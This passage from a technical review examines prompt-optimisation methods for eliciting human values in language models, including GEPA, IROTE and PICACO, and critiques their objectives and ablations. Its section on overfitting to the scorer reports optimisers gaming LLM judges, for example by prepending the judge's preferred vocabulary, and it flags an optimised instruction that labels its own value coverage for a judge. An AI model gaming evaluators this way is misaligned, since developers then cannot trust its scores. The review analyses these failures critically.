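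Using the minimum protects the lowest-scoring value but ignores improvements to the others. A prompt that scored (5, 2.9) would rank below B, and one noisy rating could decide the result.

The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. If half of a prompt's responses score (5, 1) and the other half score (1, 5), its averages are (3, 3), the same as B's, although every response neglects a value. The minimum of those averages is 3. Taking the minimum for each response and then averaging gives 1, which shows the neglect. A Pareto front built from average scores would not show it either.

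Li and colleagues also consider maximising one objective while keeping the others above a floor. If tradition is the main objective and stimulation has a floor of 3, only B qualifies. This approach suits helpfulness and harmlessness because a developer can set a floor for harmlessness and maximise helpfulness. It suits tradition and stimulation less well unless the user has said which matters more.

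To find the best prompt that meets the floor, Li and colleagues test a fixed list of candidates in rounds. After each round, they rank the prompts that appear to meet the floor by their main score, followed by the rest in order of how close they come to it. They then drop the lowest-ranked prompts and spend the next part of the budget on the others. The method recovered over 80% of the utility of the best qualifying prompt on one summarisation dataset and over 90% on another, while the baselines recovered 20–50%.

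### Pareto fronts and written feedback

Most of the recent multi-objective prompt optimisers balance accuracy and cost. *MOPrompt* (2025) searches for trade-offs between accuracy and prompt length. In a test on Portuguese sentiment analysis, it found a prompt that matched the best baseline's accuracy of 0.97 with 31% fewer tokens. *MO-CAPO* (2026) also includes cost in a multi-objective search.

*MAGE* (2026), which has three objectives including accuracy and length, shows that a Pareto front needs enough candidates to be useful. With three new prompts per round, the prompts' accuracies were too similar for the front to guide the search, but with five the front became informative. A front over eight values might need many more candidates, since a prompt can stay on the front by doing best on just one value.

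A front also lets a developer put off choosing between values. *MOAE* (2026), a method for AI agents, keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates and applies a preference only at deployment. A developer could run one search for value prompts, then give A to a user who cares mostly about tradition and B to a user who wants more balance.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines a Pareto front with written feedback. The method, short for Genetic-Pareto, runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and records the model's outputs, its reasoning, the scores and any comments from the evaluator. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set.

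For values, the evaluator's comments could be as specific as "the response praises the family's customs, but nothing it suggests is new." This would give the optimiser model much more information than a total score of 7 out of 10.

GEPA builds its Pareto front over validation examples rather than objectives. It keeps prompts that get the best score on at least one example, removes any that another prompt dominates, and selects one of the rest to revise, with a higher chance for prompts that lead on more examples. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. If each example's score were an average over several values, the front could still hide a neglected value. *TextBO* (2025) points out that GEPA cannot maintain the front if the developer receives only scores aggregated across examples.

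Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks covering question answering, maths, following instructions, checking claims and protecting privacy. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.23 to 54.85. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.91 and used about six times as many trial runs on average. On four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.44 points with the Pareto front, compared with 6.05 for a version that always revised the best prompt so far.

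The privacy task is the closest to a human value, and GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score on it from 80.82 to 91.85. But Agrawal and colleagues report only a single score for this task, so the result does not show how GEPA handles several values.

Prompt search can fail on preferences. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to use GEPA to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents. Each response scored 1 if its endorsement label matched the human one and 0 otherwise. After about 8,000 scoring calls, GEPA had not proposed any instruction that beat the original. This may be because whether to endorse an action depends on the details of each case, which a general instruction cannot easily cover.

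*EvoPref* (2026) uses helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives in an evolutionary search. Some of its solutions scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness. The two objectives had a correlation of −0.67. These results support keeping the scores separate, but *EvoPref* compares its search with gradient-based training, so they don't establish that changing the prompt alone would produce the same range. The Pareto-based prompt optimisers above were tested on objectives such as accuracy and length, and none was tested on a set of human values such as tradition and stimulation.

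### IROTE's self-reflections

In *IROTE*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that bring out human values. They worry that ordinary prompts can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing how it handles open-ended tasks. Their method draws on a psychological theory that people form their traits by reflecting on experiences that matter to their identity. It searches for a short self-reflection to put in the prompt, such as "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics" for the value of security.

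A good reflection should bring out the trait without wasting words. Bai and colleagues express this as

*e*\* = arg maxₑ [TC(*e*, *E*) + *β* *I*ₑ(*v*; *y*|*x*)],

where *v* is the trait, *E* is a set of *K* candidate reflections and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The second term is therefore high when the responses reveal a lot about the trait. The first term uses total correlation, a measure of how strongly several variables depend on one another:

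TC(*e*, *E*) = Σₖ *I*(*e*, *e*ₖ) − *I*(*e*, *E*).

This rewards content that the candidates share. Suppose three candidates mention planning for emergencies but only one mentions a first-aid kit, and each detail carries one unit of information. If the final reflection includes emergency planning, the sum counts it three times and the last term subtracts it once, for a net gain of two. If it includes the first-aid kit, the sum counts it once and the last term subtracts it once, for no net gain.

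The objective resembles an information bottleneck, a method of compressing a text or signal while keeping the information that helps predict something else. Here, the reflection must be short but still bring out the trait.

IROTE starts with ten reflections written by GPT-4o and then repeats two steps for five rounds:

1. The target model describes behaviours that fit each candidate reflection. It uses them to write several revised reflections, and IROTE keeps the one that best captures what the candidates and behaviours have in common.
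2. The target model answers a set of training prompts with that reflection in place, and an evaluator scores how clearly each response expresses the trait. The model then writes ten new reflections, and IROTE keeps the highest-scoring one for the next round.

The score in the second step is

*R*₂(*e*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ₑ(*y*ᵢⱼ|*x*ᵢ) log *q*(*v*|*y*ᵢⱼ, *x*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of training prompts, *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th response to prompt *x*ᵢ, and *q* is the evaluator's estimate of how well that response reflects the trait. A reflection scores well if it makes responses that express the trait more likely. Many black-box services do not reveal *p*ₑ, but a developer can estimate the expected log score by sampling new responses with each reflection and averaging.

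Bai and colleagues tested Schwartz's ten values, five moral foundations and five personality traits. They used some questionnaires to optimise the reflections, and other questionnaires and open-ended tasks to test them. In one of these tasks, AdAEM, the model answers questions about controversial topics and is scored on how well its answers express a Schwartz value. The comparison methods included Anthology, which gives the model a life story, and EvoPrompt, a general optimiser that mutates and combines prompts.

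| Target model | Measure | No added prompt | Anthology | EvoPrompt | IROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdAEM | 32.74 | 72.40 | 76.48 | 80.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of eight tests | 60.49 | 74.50 | 77.73 | 80.01 |
| Mistral-7B | AdAEM | 32.49 | 43.57 | 46.15 | 56.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of eight tests | 60.91 | 70.31 | 73.65 | 78.65 |
| GPT-4o | AdAEM | 33.57 | 93.06 | 86.07 | 92.70 |
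| GPT-4o | Average of eight tests | 57.33 | 74.30 | 77.15 | 78.20 |

IROTE had the best average for all three models, but its lead over EvoPrompt shrank to about one point with GPT-4o. It came first in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and test, second in 11 and third in one. Its reflections were also short. In one example, it expressed sanctity in 42 words, while the Anthology life story took 288.

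All these experiments elicited one trait at a time. They show that a search can find text that brings out tradition or stimulation, but not that it can find text that brings out both at once. Joining two reflections might not work, since Rozen and colleagues found that describing a person with one value lowers a model's scores for the opposing values. Bai and colleagues found that reflections of about 50 tokens generally worked best and that longer ones could reduce performance, which leaves little room for a set of eight values.

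### Overfitting to the scorer

An optimised prompt may work well only on the queries used to find it. OPRO's training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than its test accuracy. However, accuracy on a separate validation set rose and fell with training accuracy, so the instructions that scored best in training were still good choices. Developers can check for this overfitting by testing the final prompt on new queries.

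New queries don't help if the judge is wrong, because it will make the same mistakes on them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the true quality of a system's outputs, *J*, from the score used to optimise the system, *Ĵ*. A clear warning sign is *Ĵ* rising while *J* falls. A judge that rates every response one point too high doesn't cause this, because the ranking of prompts stays the same. But if the judge gives an extra point to responses that use the word "tradition", the search will favour prompts that make the model use the word. The result is superficial value mention, in which a response names the values without applying them to the query.

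*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an earlier paper by Wahi, describes a similar case in a system that identified defects and explained its findings. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the system's findings did not change. The judge had also overfitted. After tuning, it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full test suite.

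These figures come from one author's account of one system, but value scores are probably at least as vulnerable. A defect is real or not regardless of the judge's verdict, whereas a value score can often be checked only against another judge or human raters. Using a different judge for the final test helps only if the two judges have different weaknesses.

Developers can also read the winning prompt, which is an advantage over changes to a model's weights. For example, they would easily spot an instruction to name each value in the first sentence. Wahi cautions that even a readable change can have hard-to-predict effects, so developers still need to look at the responses.

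Luck can also affect the search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a maths test from 85.2% to 90.8%. The improvement held on new problems, but it came from one optimisation run, and another run might not find an equally good prompt.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Developers replace models often, and repeating the search for each one would be expensive. GEPA offers some encouraging evidence that prompts can be reused across models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B, and the same prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. However, just over half of the total gain from the transferred prompts came from a single question-answering task. Across the other five tasks, the average gain was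 5.3 points with the transferred prompts and 8.4 with direct optimisation.

Even the ranking of two prompts can change between models. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K tests with PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, compared with 58.8% for a longer version of the same idea. With text-bison, another Google model, the longer version scored higher, at 65.6% to 64.4%. The instructions also appeared in a different position for each model, which may explain part of the reversal.

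Value prompts may transfer less well than task instructions because they leave more to interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines written lists of principles that language models use to judge which of two responses is better. The same list can lead to materially different decisions depending on which model applies it, because the model has to decide which principles matter in a case and how to resolve conflicts between them. A prompt that asks for tradition and stimulation leaves the same decisions to the target model. A developer who changes models should therefore measure each value separately again, because the total could stay the same while the balance between the values shifts.

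## Optimising one prompt for several values with total correlation

Jiang and colleagues propose PICACO, which searches for one meta-instruction that covers a whole set of values. Like OPRO, it asks a language model to improve on earlier instructions of known quality. It differs mainly in how it scores them, using a version of total correlation applied to the values in the set and the model's response. IROTE uses total correlation to find what several candidate reflections have in common.

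### What the objective measures

For a set *V* of *K* values, PICACO looks for the instruction

*e*\* = arg maxₑ [Σₖ *I*ₑ(*v*ₖ; *y*|*x*) − *I*ₑ(*V*; *y*|*x*)],

where *v*ₖ is the *k*th value, *x* the query and *y* the response.

Mutual information only makes sense for things that could have turned out differently, so suppose a developer tosses one coin to decide whether to ask for tradition and another to decide whether to ask for stimulation. *I*ₑ(*v*ₖ; *y*|*x*) measures how much a reader of the response learns about one coin. The response carries one bit of information about tradition if the reader can always tell whether the developer asked for it, and none if the response gives no clue. *I*ₑ(*V*; *y*|*x*) measures how much the reader learns about both coins together.

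Jiang and colleagues argue that the sum makes the response informative about each value, and the subtraction minimises conflict and redundancy within the set. They write that maximising the objective achieves "maximal compatibility with all values".

Their paper does not include a small worked example of the objective, so the calculation below provides one, using only the definition. It covers three ways the two requests could be related. They could be independent, with a separate coin flip deciding each request; identical, with one flip deciding whether the developer asks for both or neither; or opposites, with one flip deciding which of the two the developer asks for.

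| Relation between the values | What the response shows | Sum of separate information | Joint information | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both values | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Independent | Tradition only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Independent | Neither value | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Identical | Both values | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Opposite | Both values | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

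With independent values, a response that shows both of them perfectly scores no better than a response that ignores them. Rewriting the objective shows why:

Σₖ *I*ₑ(*v*ₖ; *y*|*x*) − *I*ₑ(*V*; *y*|*x*) = TC(*V*|*x*) − TC(*V*|*x*, *y*).

Total correlation measures how strongly the values depend on one another. A response's score is the total correlation before anyone reads the response, minus the total correlation afterwards. If the values are independent, the first term is zero, and because total correlation cannot be negative, no response can score above zero.

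The literal objective therefore rewards overlap among the values. It can't distinguish helpful overlap from conflict, since identical and opposite values both score 1 bit. Rewarding overlap makes sense in IROTE, where the goal is to capture the content that the candidate reflections share. But a developer who asks for tradition and stimulation wants both values in the response, whether or not they have anything in common.

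Subtracting *I*ₑ(*V*; *y*|*x*) in the main objective is also odd, because this term is high when the response reveals a lot about the whole value set, which seems like something to increase. Jiang and colleagues do try to increase it in one of their ablations, which are tests of the method with parts removed. They show that if the values don't overlap too much, raising the sum of the separate terms also raises a lower limit on the joint information.

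A more basic problem is that in actual use the developer always asks for both values, so there is no coin toss. Jiang and colleagues assume this in their derivation when they fix each *v*ₖ at the requested value. But a response can't provide information about a request that never varies, so all the mutual information terms become zero for every instruction. Whatever makes PICACO work must therefore come from the practical score that replaces the objective, and that score needs its own justification.

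### From the objective to a score

Jiang and colleagues replace the objective with a lower bound that they can estimate. Under certain conditions, the objective is at least as high as this bound.

The method estimates how much information the response carries about each value using an evaluator, *q*(*v*ₖ|*x*, *y*), which scores how well the response reflects that value. The average of log *q* is a lower bound on the mutual information for any evaluator, and a better evaluator makes the bound tighter.

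The joint information needs an upper bound because the objective subtracts it. Jiang and colleagues represent the value set by a text, *s*, from which a reader could work out the values. A response can't contain more information about the values than about the text that determines them, so they bound the information about *s* instead. They estimate this bound by comparing how closely *s* fits responses written with and without the meta-instruction, as measured by *r*(*s*|*x*, *y*).

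Together, these steps give the practical score:

*β* Σₖ E[log *q*(*v*ₖ|*x*, *y*)] − E[log *r*(*s*|*x*, *y*)] + E[log *r*(*s*|*x*, *ŷ*)].

Here *y* is a response written with the meta-instruction, *ŷ* is a response from the same model without it, and E is the average over queries and responses. The score contains a reward for each value, a penalty for copying *s*, and a baseline that measures how much the model's responses resemble *s* even without the meta-instruction.

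For the bakery query, *s* might explain that tradition preserves what earlier generations built and that stimulation brings excitement and growth. A response that repeats these points without giving advice would closely resemble *s* and get a large penalty. The suggestion of a year away with an agreed return should earn the reward for both values with a smaller penalty.

This practical score is much easier to defend than the objective. It rewards expressing all the values, discourages superficial mentions of them, and doesn't depend on whether the values overlap. But these are ordinary design arguments that don't rely on total correlation.

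The weight *β* and the text *s* depend on the value set. For the two Schwartz sets, *s* consists of the target model's explanations of the values, and *β* is 0.5. For helpful and harmless values, *s* consists of demonstration conversations, and *β* is 5. Relative to the value reward, the copying penalty therefore counts ten times as much for the Schwartz sets as for helpful and harmless values. Jiang and colleagues chose the explanations for the Schwartz sets to keep the model from explaining the values instead of answering the query.

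Choosing 0.5 also weakens the link to the objective. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so halving the value reward raises the total, which is then no longer guaranteed to stay below the objective.

### Improving the responses, then the instruction

PICACO alternates between finding better responses and finding an instruction that makes those responses more likely. Jiang and colleagues run it for up to 10 rounds on 50 queries for each value set.

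The starting instruction for a set of Schwartz values only names the values. Jiang and colleagues keep it this short to avoid severe superficial mention of the values. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they turn each value's definition into an instruction and join these instructions.

PICACO also uses a pool of eight demonstrations for each value set. GPT-4o drafts the answers, and people edit them until the evaluator gives them high scores. One demonstration for modern liberalism asks whether legalised gambling helps local economies. Its answer agrees that gambling creates jobs, and adds that the new work encourages self-directed careers and that casinos offer sensory enjoyment. Three randomly chosen demonstrations accompany the meta-instruction whenever the model responds, including in the final tests. PICACO's results therefore come from both the instruction and the demonstrations, although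 it optimises only the instruction.

Each round begins with the response enhancement step:

1. The target model writes 10 new responses to each of the 50 queries, using the best instruction so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, which serves as the evaluator, rates how well each response reflects every value. An embedding model measures how closely the response resembles *s*.
3. PICACO adds the new responses to a pool for each query and keeps the 10 with the best combination of high value scores and little copying.

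A good response from the second round can stay in the pool until the end if nothing better replaces it. For the baseline, PICACO also keeps 15 "noisy" responses to each query, which the model generates without the meta-instruction. PICACO can collect these once and reuse them in every round.

The instruction refinement step then looks for a better instruction:

1. The target model, which normally also serves as the optimiser model, writes 15 new instructions. Each request shows it three demonstrations and four earlier instructions, labelled from poor to good, and asks for a better one that covers all the values within a word limit.
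2. PICACO scores the 15 new instructions and the 15 best earlier ones against the current pool.
3. The instruction with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next round.

To score an instruction, PICACO checks how likely it is to produce the responses in the pool:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ₑ(*y*ᵢⱼ|*x*ᵢ) + baseline.

*N* is the number of queries, *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th response in the pool for query *x*ᵢ, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ combines that response's value reward and copying penalty. The evaluator has already rated every response in the pool, so PICACO needs no new ratings to test a new instruction. GPT-4o-mini rates only about 5,000 responses across all 10 rounds.

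In this formula, the baseline adds the same amount to every candidate's score, because the noisy responses come from the model without any meta-instruction. It therefore leaves the candidates' ranking unchanged and can't guard against instructions that produce more useless detail than the bare model would, though Jiang and colleagues describe it as doing so.

### What the optimised instructions look like

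The search produced very different instructions for the Confucian set depending on the target model. The one for Gemini 1.5 Flash is a paragraph of general advice that explains each value in a few words, such as compassion and kindness for benevolence. It calls for responses that follow ethical and legal standards, respect the role of traditions in strong communities and keep everyone safe. If the values conflict, the model should look for a balanced solution that minimises harm and serves the collective good.

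The instruction for o4-mini is a procedure called the HELPS Protocol. For benevolence, the model must acknowledge the user's feelings and either ask a clarifying question or restate the concern. For conformity, it must cite a law, an ethical principle or a community norm. For tradition, it must include a proverb, custom or story and explain its origin. For security, it must give two possible risks, a safeguard for each and a fallback option. The response ends with a short checklist that labels how it addressed the values.

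Under this procedure, a response to the bakery query might acknowledge that the decision is painful, mention what adult children owe their parents, quote a proverb about bread, and warn that the start-up could fail and the family could fall out. The procedure is a practical answer to the instruction bottleneck because it gives each value its own task, so the model is unlikely to forget one. The responses could also become tiresome, since a user who wants one sentence completed would still get a proverb and warnings about two risks.

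The closing checklist is more worrying because it instructs the model to tell the reader, or a judge model, that the response reflects the values. The copying penalty is supposed to discourage something close to this, but the instruction still scored best in the search. A developer who read the instruction could delete the checklist and test it again.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the instructions instead of the target model. The scores barely changed, so PICACO does not seem to depend on a strong optimiser model.

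### Similarity in place of probability

The formulas require probabilities that a black-box model doesn't provide. Jiang and colleagues replace them with quantities that they can calculate from text alone.

The method estimates *p*ₑ(*y*|*x*), the probability that an instruction produces a particular response *y*, by sampling 10 new responses with that instruction and averaging their similarity to *y*. It measures similarity as the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This value is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings.

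The result is better understood as a measure of how typical the response is under that instruction than as a probability. Any particular 150-word response is extremely unlikely, but its average similarity to other responses on the same subject might be 0.8. Typicality is reasonable to measure, but embeddings may miss differences that matter for values. For example, advice to stay at the bakery and advice to leave it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings could be quite similar.

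Jiang and colleagues calculate the measure of copying as

*r*(*s*|*x*, *y*) = 1 + sim(*s*, *y*) − sim(*x*, *y*).

Suppose a lecture on tradition and stimulation has a similarity of 0.8 to *s* and 0.5 to the bakery query. Then *r* is 1.3, and the score falls by the logarithm of *r*, 0.26. If a response with specific advice has these two similarities swapped, *r* is 0.7 and the score rises by 0.36. The formula therefore gives higher scores to responses that are closer to the user's question than to a general description of the values.

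A probability can't be 1.3, so the mathematical guarantee behind the upper bound doesn't carry over. That guarantee also requires *r* to capture at least some of the real dependence between the text and the response. Jiang and colleagues consider the formula sufficient because it only has to detect copied surface patterns, such as format or particular words. But embeddings mostly represent meaning, and a response that applies tradition well has to mention customs and family, as *s* does, so the formula could penalise it. Repeating the user's question could also reduce a response's penalty.

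### Turning ratings into a distribution

The evaluator's ratings raise a different problem. Jiang and colleagues convert them into a probability distribution and require the probabilities of all the values in the set to add up to 1. They do not give the conversion formula. The simplest one would divide each rating by the total:

| Ratings for tradition and stimulation | Shares | Sum of logarithms |
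|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.56 and 0.44 | −1.40 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.71 and 0.29 | −1.59 |

A response that strongly reflects both values, rated (5, 5), gets the same reward as one that barely reflects either, rated (2, 2). If one of its ratings drops to 4, the first response gets a lower reward than the second. Any formula that treats the values alike and converts their ratings into shares that add up to 1 would produce the same tie, because it gives equal ratings equal shares.

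Normalised ratings therefore give balanced prompts higher scores, regardless of how strong the ratings are. In the earlier comparison, the prompt with ratings of 5 and 2 scores higher than the prompt with two ratings of 3 if we add the logarithms of the raw ratings, but lower if we add the logarithms of the shares.

A distribution over the values shows which value a response reflects most. For each value, the objective requires a separate probability that the response reflects it, and these probabilities could all be close to 1. Dividing each rating by 5 would be a crude way to get them. It would distinguish (5, 5) from (2, 2), but it would break Jiang and colleagues' requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

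PICACO's results suggest that the search did not end in weak but balanced responses. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Confucian set, the average rating for tradition rose from 2.47 without an instruction to 3.34, and the ratings for the other three values also rose. The implementation may avoid the problem, or something else may have raised the ratings. The demonstrations already have high ratings, and the request for new instructions specifies responses that reflect the values better.

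An inaccurate evaluator only makes the lower bound looser, so Jiang and colleagues argue that the evaluator doesn't have to be accurate. But PICACO uses the score to compare instructions, and an instruction can have the higher lower bound and still be worse, just as someone known to be at least 160 cm tall can be shorter than someone known to be at least 150 cm tall.

Changing the evaluator had little effect, though. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Moonshot-V1-8k, which they consider slightly weaker, PICACO's average conformity score over three value sets fell from 3.727 to 3.719.

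### A problem with the sign

The formula for scoring instructions has another weakness when taken literally. This check, like the two-coin calculation, does not come from Jiang and colleagues.

PICACO multiplies each response's weight by its estimated likelihood. The value reward in the weight is a sum of log probabilities, so it is normally negative. With four equal shares and *β* = 0.5, it is −2.77. The copying term would have to add more than 2.77 to make the weight positive, which would require an implausibly large gap between the response's similarity to the query and its similarity to *s*.

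Suppose the pool contains a good response, which suggests a year away, and a weaker one, which mostly praises the start-up. The likelihoods below are invented:

| Instruction | Likelihood of the good response | Likelihood of the weaker response | Score with weights 3 and 1 | Score with weights −1 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | −3.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

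A wins with positive weights because it makes the good response likely, but with negative weights the winner is C, which rarely produces anything like either response. This happens because the sum covers only a small, fixed pool of responses. It couldn't happen if the sum covered every possible response and used true probabilities, because C's responses would then be included.

An implementation can solve this by shifting the weights until they are positive. Jiang and colleagues describe rescaling scores to 0–100 for their version of OPRO, but they mention no such step for PICACO. Since PICACO finds useful instructions, its implementation probably differs from the printed formula.

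### What happens when parts of the method are removed

Jiang and colleagues tested five reduced versions of PICACO with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the target model. These are the conformity scores, which for the two Schwartz sets also take account of how relevant the response is to the query:

| Version | Confucianism | Modern liberalism | Helpful and harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICACO | 3.788 | 3.135 | 4.257 | 3.727 |
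| No baseline from noisy responses | 3.691 | 3.141 | 4.217 | 3.683 |
| No baseline and no copying penalty | 3.717 | 2.907 | 4.210 | 3.611 |
| No baseline; random responses kept in place of the best | 3.705 | 3.059 | 4.182 | 3.649 |
| No baseline and no response pools | 3.725 | 3.111 | 4.236 | 3.691 |
| No new instructions after the first round | 3.719 | 2.883 | 4.158 | 3.587 |

The full method has the highest average score, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that all the parts matter. Stopping the search for new instructions after the first round lowers the average most, mainly because the score for modern liberalism falls by 0.252.

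The effect of the baseline is harder to explain, because the printed formulas imply that removing it should not change which instruction is chosen, yet the score for Confucianism falls by 0.097. The result of a search may depend heavily on luck, although the search with the Moonshot evaluator gave scores close to the original results (3.796 on Confucianism, 3.107 on modern liberalism and 4.255 on the helpful and harmless set). Alternatively, the implementation may use the noisy responses in a way that the formulas leave out. Repeating each search several times would help to settle this, but Jiang and colleagues report only one score for each version.

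Three of the other versions also lack the baseline, so it is fairer to compare them with the version that lacks only the baseline than with full PICACO. In that comparison, removing the copying penalty lowers the score for modern liberalism from 3.141 to 2.907, slightly raises the score for Confucianism, and barely changes the score for helpful and harmless values. The last result is not surprising, because the penalty has a small relative weight for those values. It is less clear why the penalty doesn't help with Confucianism, which has the same settings as modern liberalism.

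Removing the response pools doesn't seem to hurt performance in the fairer comparison. Without the pools, the target model writes new responses for each instruction and PICACO scores them directly, without the alternating procedure. This version averages 3.691, compared with 3.683 for the version that keeps the pool of good responses.

Jiang and colleagues attribute PICACO's advantage to the total correlation objective, but the ablations can only test the practical score. They somewhat support the copying penalty, at least for modern liberalism, and more strongly support continued searching. Neither result shows that rewarding total correlation is a good idea, since a developer could add the same penalty to OPRO without using any information theory.

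### The cost of a search

A full search needs about 1.5 million generated responses. In each round, PICACO scores 30 instructions on 50 queries. Each query has 10 responses in the pool, and PICACO samples 10 new responses to estimate the likelihood of each one. This adds up to

30 × 50 × 10 × 10 = 150,000

responses per round, or 1.5 million over 10 rounds. Everything else, including the noisy responses, adds only about 13,000.

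Jiang and colleagues estimate that the search costs about $250 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, depending on how the developer implements the repeated sampling. The search doesn't require a GPU for the target model, but the embedding model they used needs about 3 GB of GPU memory. They acknowledge that this costs more than writing a prompt by hand but expect it to be much cheaper than collecting data and fine-tuning a model.

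PICACO could probably generate fewer responses by comparing all 10 responses in the pool with the same 10 samples when it estimates how likely an instruction is to produce each one. This would reduce the total to roughly 160,000. The version without response pools should also be much cheaper to run, although it would need more ratings from the evaluator. Given its scores, a developer with a limited budget might reasonably start with this version.

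The cost is for one value set and one target model. At $250 each, optimising an instruction for all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values would cost $11,250, and all 210 sets of four would cost $52,500. A company could afford to optimise prompts for a few fixed sets. The cost would be harder to justify for value sets that change with every user and question, and adapting to such changes was one of the main reasons to use prompts.

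When a new value is added to the set, Jiang and colleagues suggest starting from the existing instruction and running a few more rounds of optimisation with that value included. During a live conversation, a system could retrieve the closest instruction from a database of earlier results and improve it in the background. These are rough ideas that they have not tested.

### Separating what values share from where they conflict

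PICACO mainly addresses the instruction bottleneck among compatible values. For values that conflict, Jiang and colleagues propose splitting each one into a shared part, marked *s*, and a specific part that conflicts, marked *u*, so that *v*₁ = (*v*₁ˢ, *v*₁ᵘ) and *v*₂ = (*v*₂ˢ, *v*₂ᵘ). The superscript *s* does not refer to the descriptive text.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the shared part is a response that is both helpful and harmless. The specific parts are a response that is helpful but harmful and one that is harmless but useless. In another example, security means hoping that nothing bad happens and stimulation means needing new challenges. They suggest that these two values share a need to feel capable in dealing with the world.

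The objective then splits into two parts as well:

TC(*v*₁ˢ, *v*₂ˢ; *y*|*x*) + *λ*Δ,

with

Δ = *I*(*v*₁ᵘ; *y*|*v*₁ˢ, *x*) + *I*(*v*₂ᵘ; *y*|*v*₂ˢ, *x*) − *I*(*v*₁ᵘ, *v*₂ᵘ; *y*|*v*₁ˢ, *v*₂ˢ, *x*).

Δ covers the conflicting parts, and the weight *λ* sets how much they count. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original objective, while *λ* = 0 leaves only the common ground. Jiang and colleagues expect a higher *λ* to make the response cover more of what is specific to each value, and a negative *λ* to make it avoid those parts. For the bakery query, a response built only on common ground might say that the user should do work they can be proud of. This advice is compatible with both values but doesn't help the user decide.

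Jiang and colleagues expect a compromise when the specific parts can't be reconciled, and they recognise that it loses information about the disagreement. The subtracted term in Δ measures how much the response reveals about the two conflicting parts together, including how they conflict. Maximising Δ pushes this term down.

The bakery compromise, "Take the job for a year and then come back", could be the right advice for someone with a mild attachment to the bakery and a mild wish for change, or a midpoint for someone who feels both very strongly. A reader who sees only the advice can't tell which situation the user is in, or what the user would lose with either choice. A response could preserve this information by adding that a year away may hurt the user's parents and that coming back may mean leaving the start-up just as it begins to succeed.

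*λ* probably would not work as described, because Δ has the same form as the original objective. If the specific parts are independent given the shared parts, a response that fully shows both specific parts scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and so does a vague compromise that shows neither. Increasing *λ* leaves both scores at zero, so it would not make the model cover more of either value.

The extension is theoretical. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how to find the shared part of two values in practice, and they have not run a search with *λ*. They consider compromises acceptable when the conflicting values matter equally. When one matters more, they suggest training a component to infer the weights from the context, but this would require more data and lose some of the advantage of using only a prompt.

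Jiang and colleagues did test the ordinary version of PICACO on two pairs of opposed values, tradition with hedonism and self-direction with conformity. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to complete the sentence "When I am perseverant, I..." with self-direction and conformity in mind. With PICACO, it described perseverance as self-directed and then as "conformity to the principles of diligence and persistence". Jiang and colleagues present this as a thoughtful integration of the two values. But conformity in Schwartz's sense concerns other people's expectations, not one's own principles of diligence, so the completion removes the conflict only by changing the meaning of the word. The plain instruction produced a more conventional sentence about pursuing goals independently while respecting other people's norms and expectations, which arguably stays closer to both values.

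*Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* makes a similar distinction between shared and specific parts, but applies it to methods that change a model's weights by training a separate expert for each value and then merging the experts. Separate training is not enough to keep the values apart, because real data often reflect several related values at once. The experts can therefore end up very similar, and changing the contribution of one value may unintentionally affect the others.

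## Handling each value separately and combining the results

A developer can also prompt for each value separately. For the bakery query, the developer could request advice that reflects tradition in one call to the model and advice that reflects stimulation in another. The first prompt doesn't mention stimulation, so stimulation can't crowd out tradition in that call. The user still needs one answer, so a further step has to combine the results.

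### Modular Pluralism

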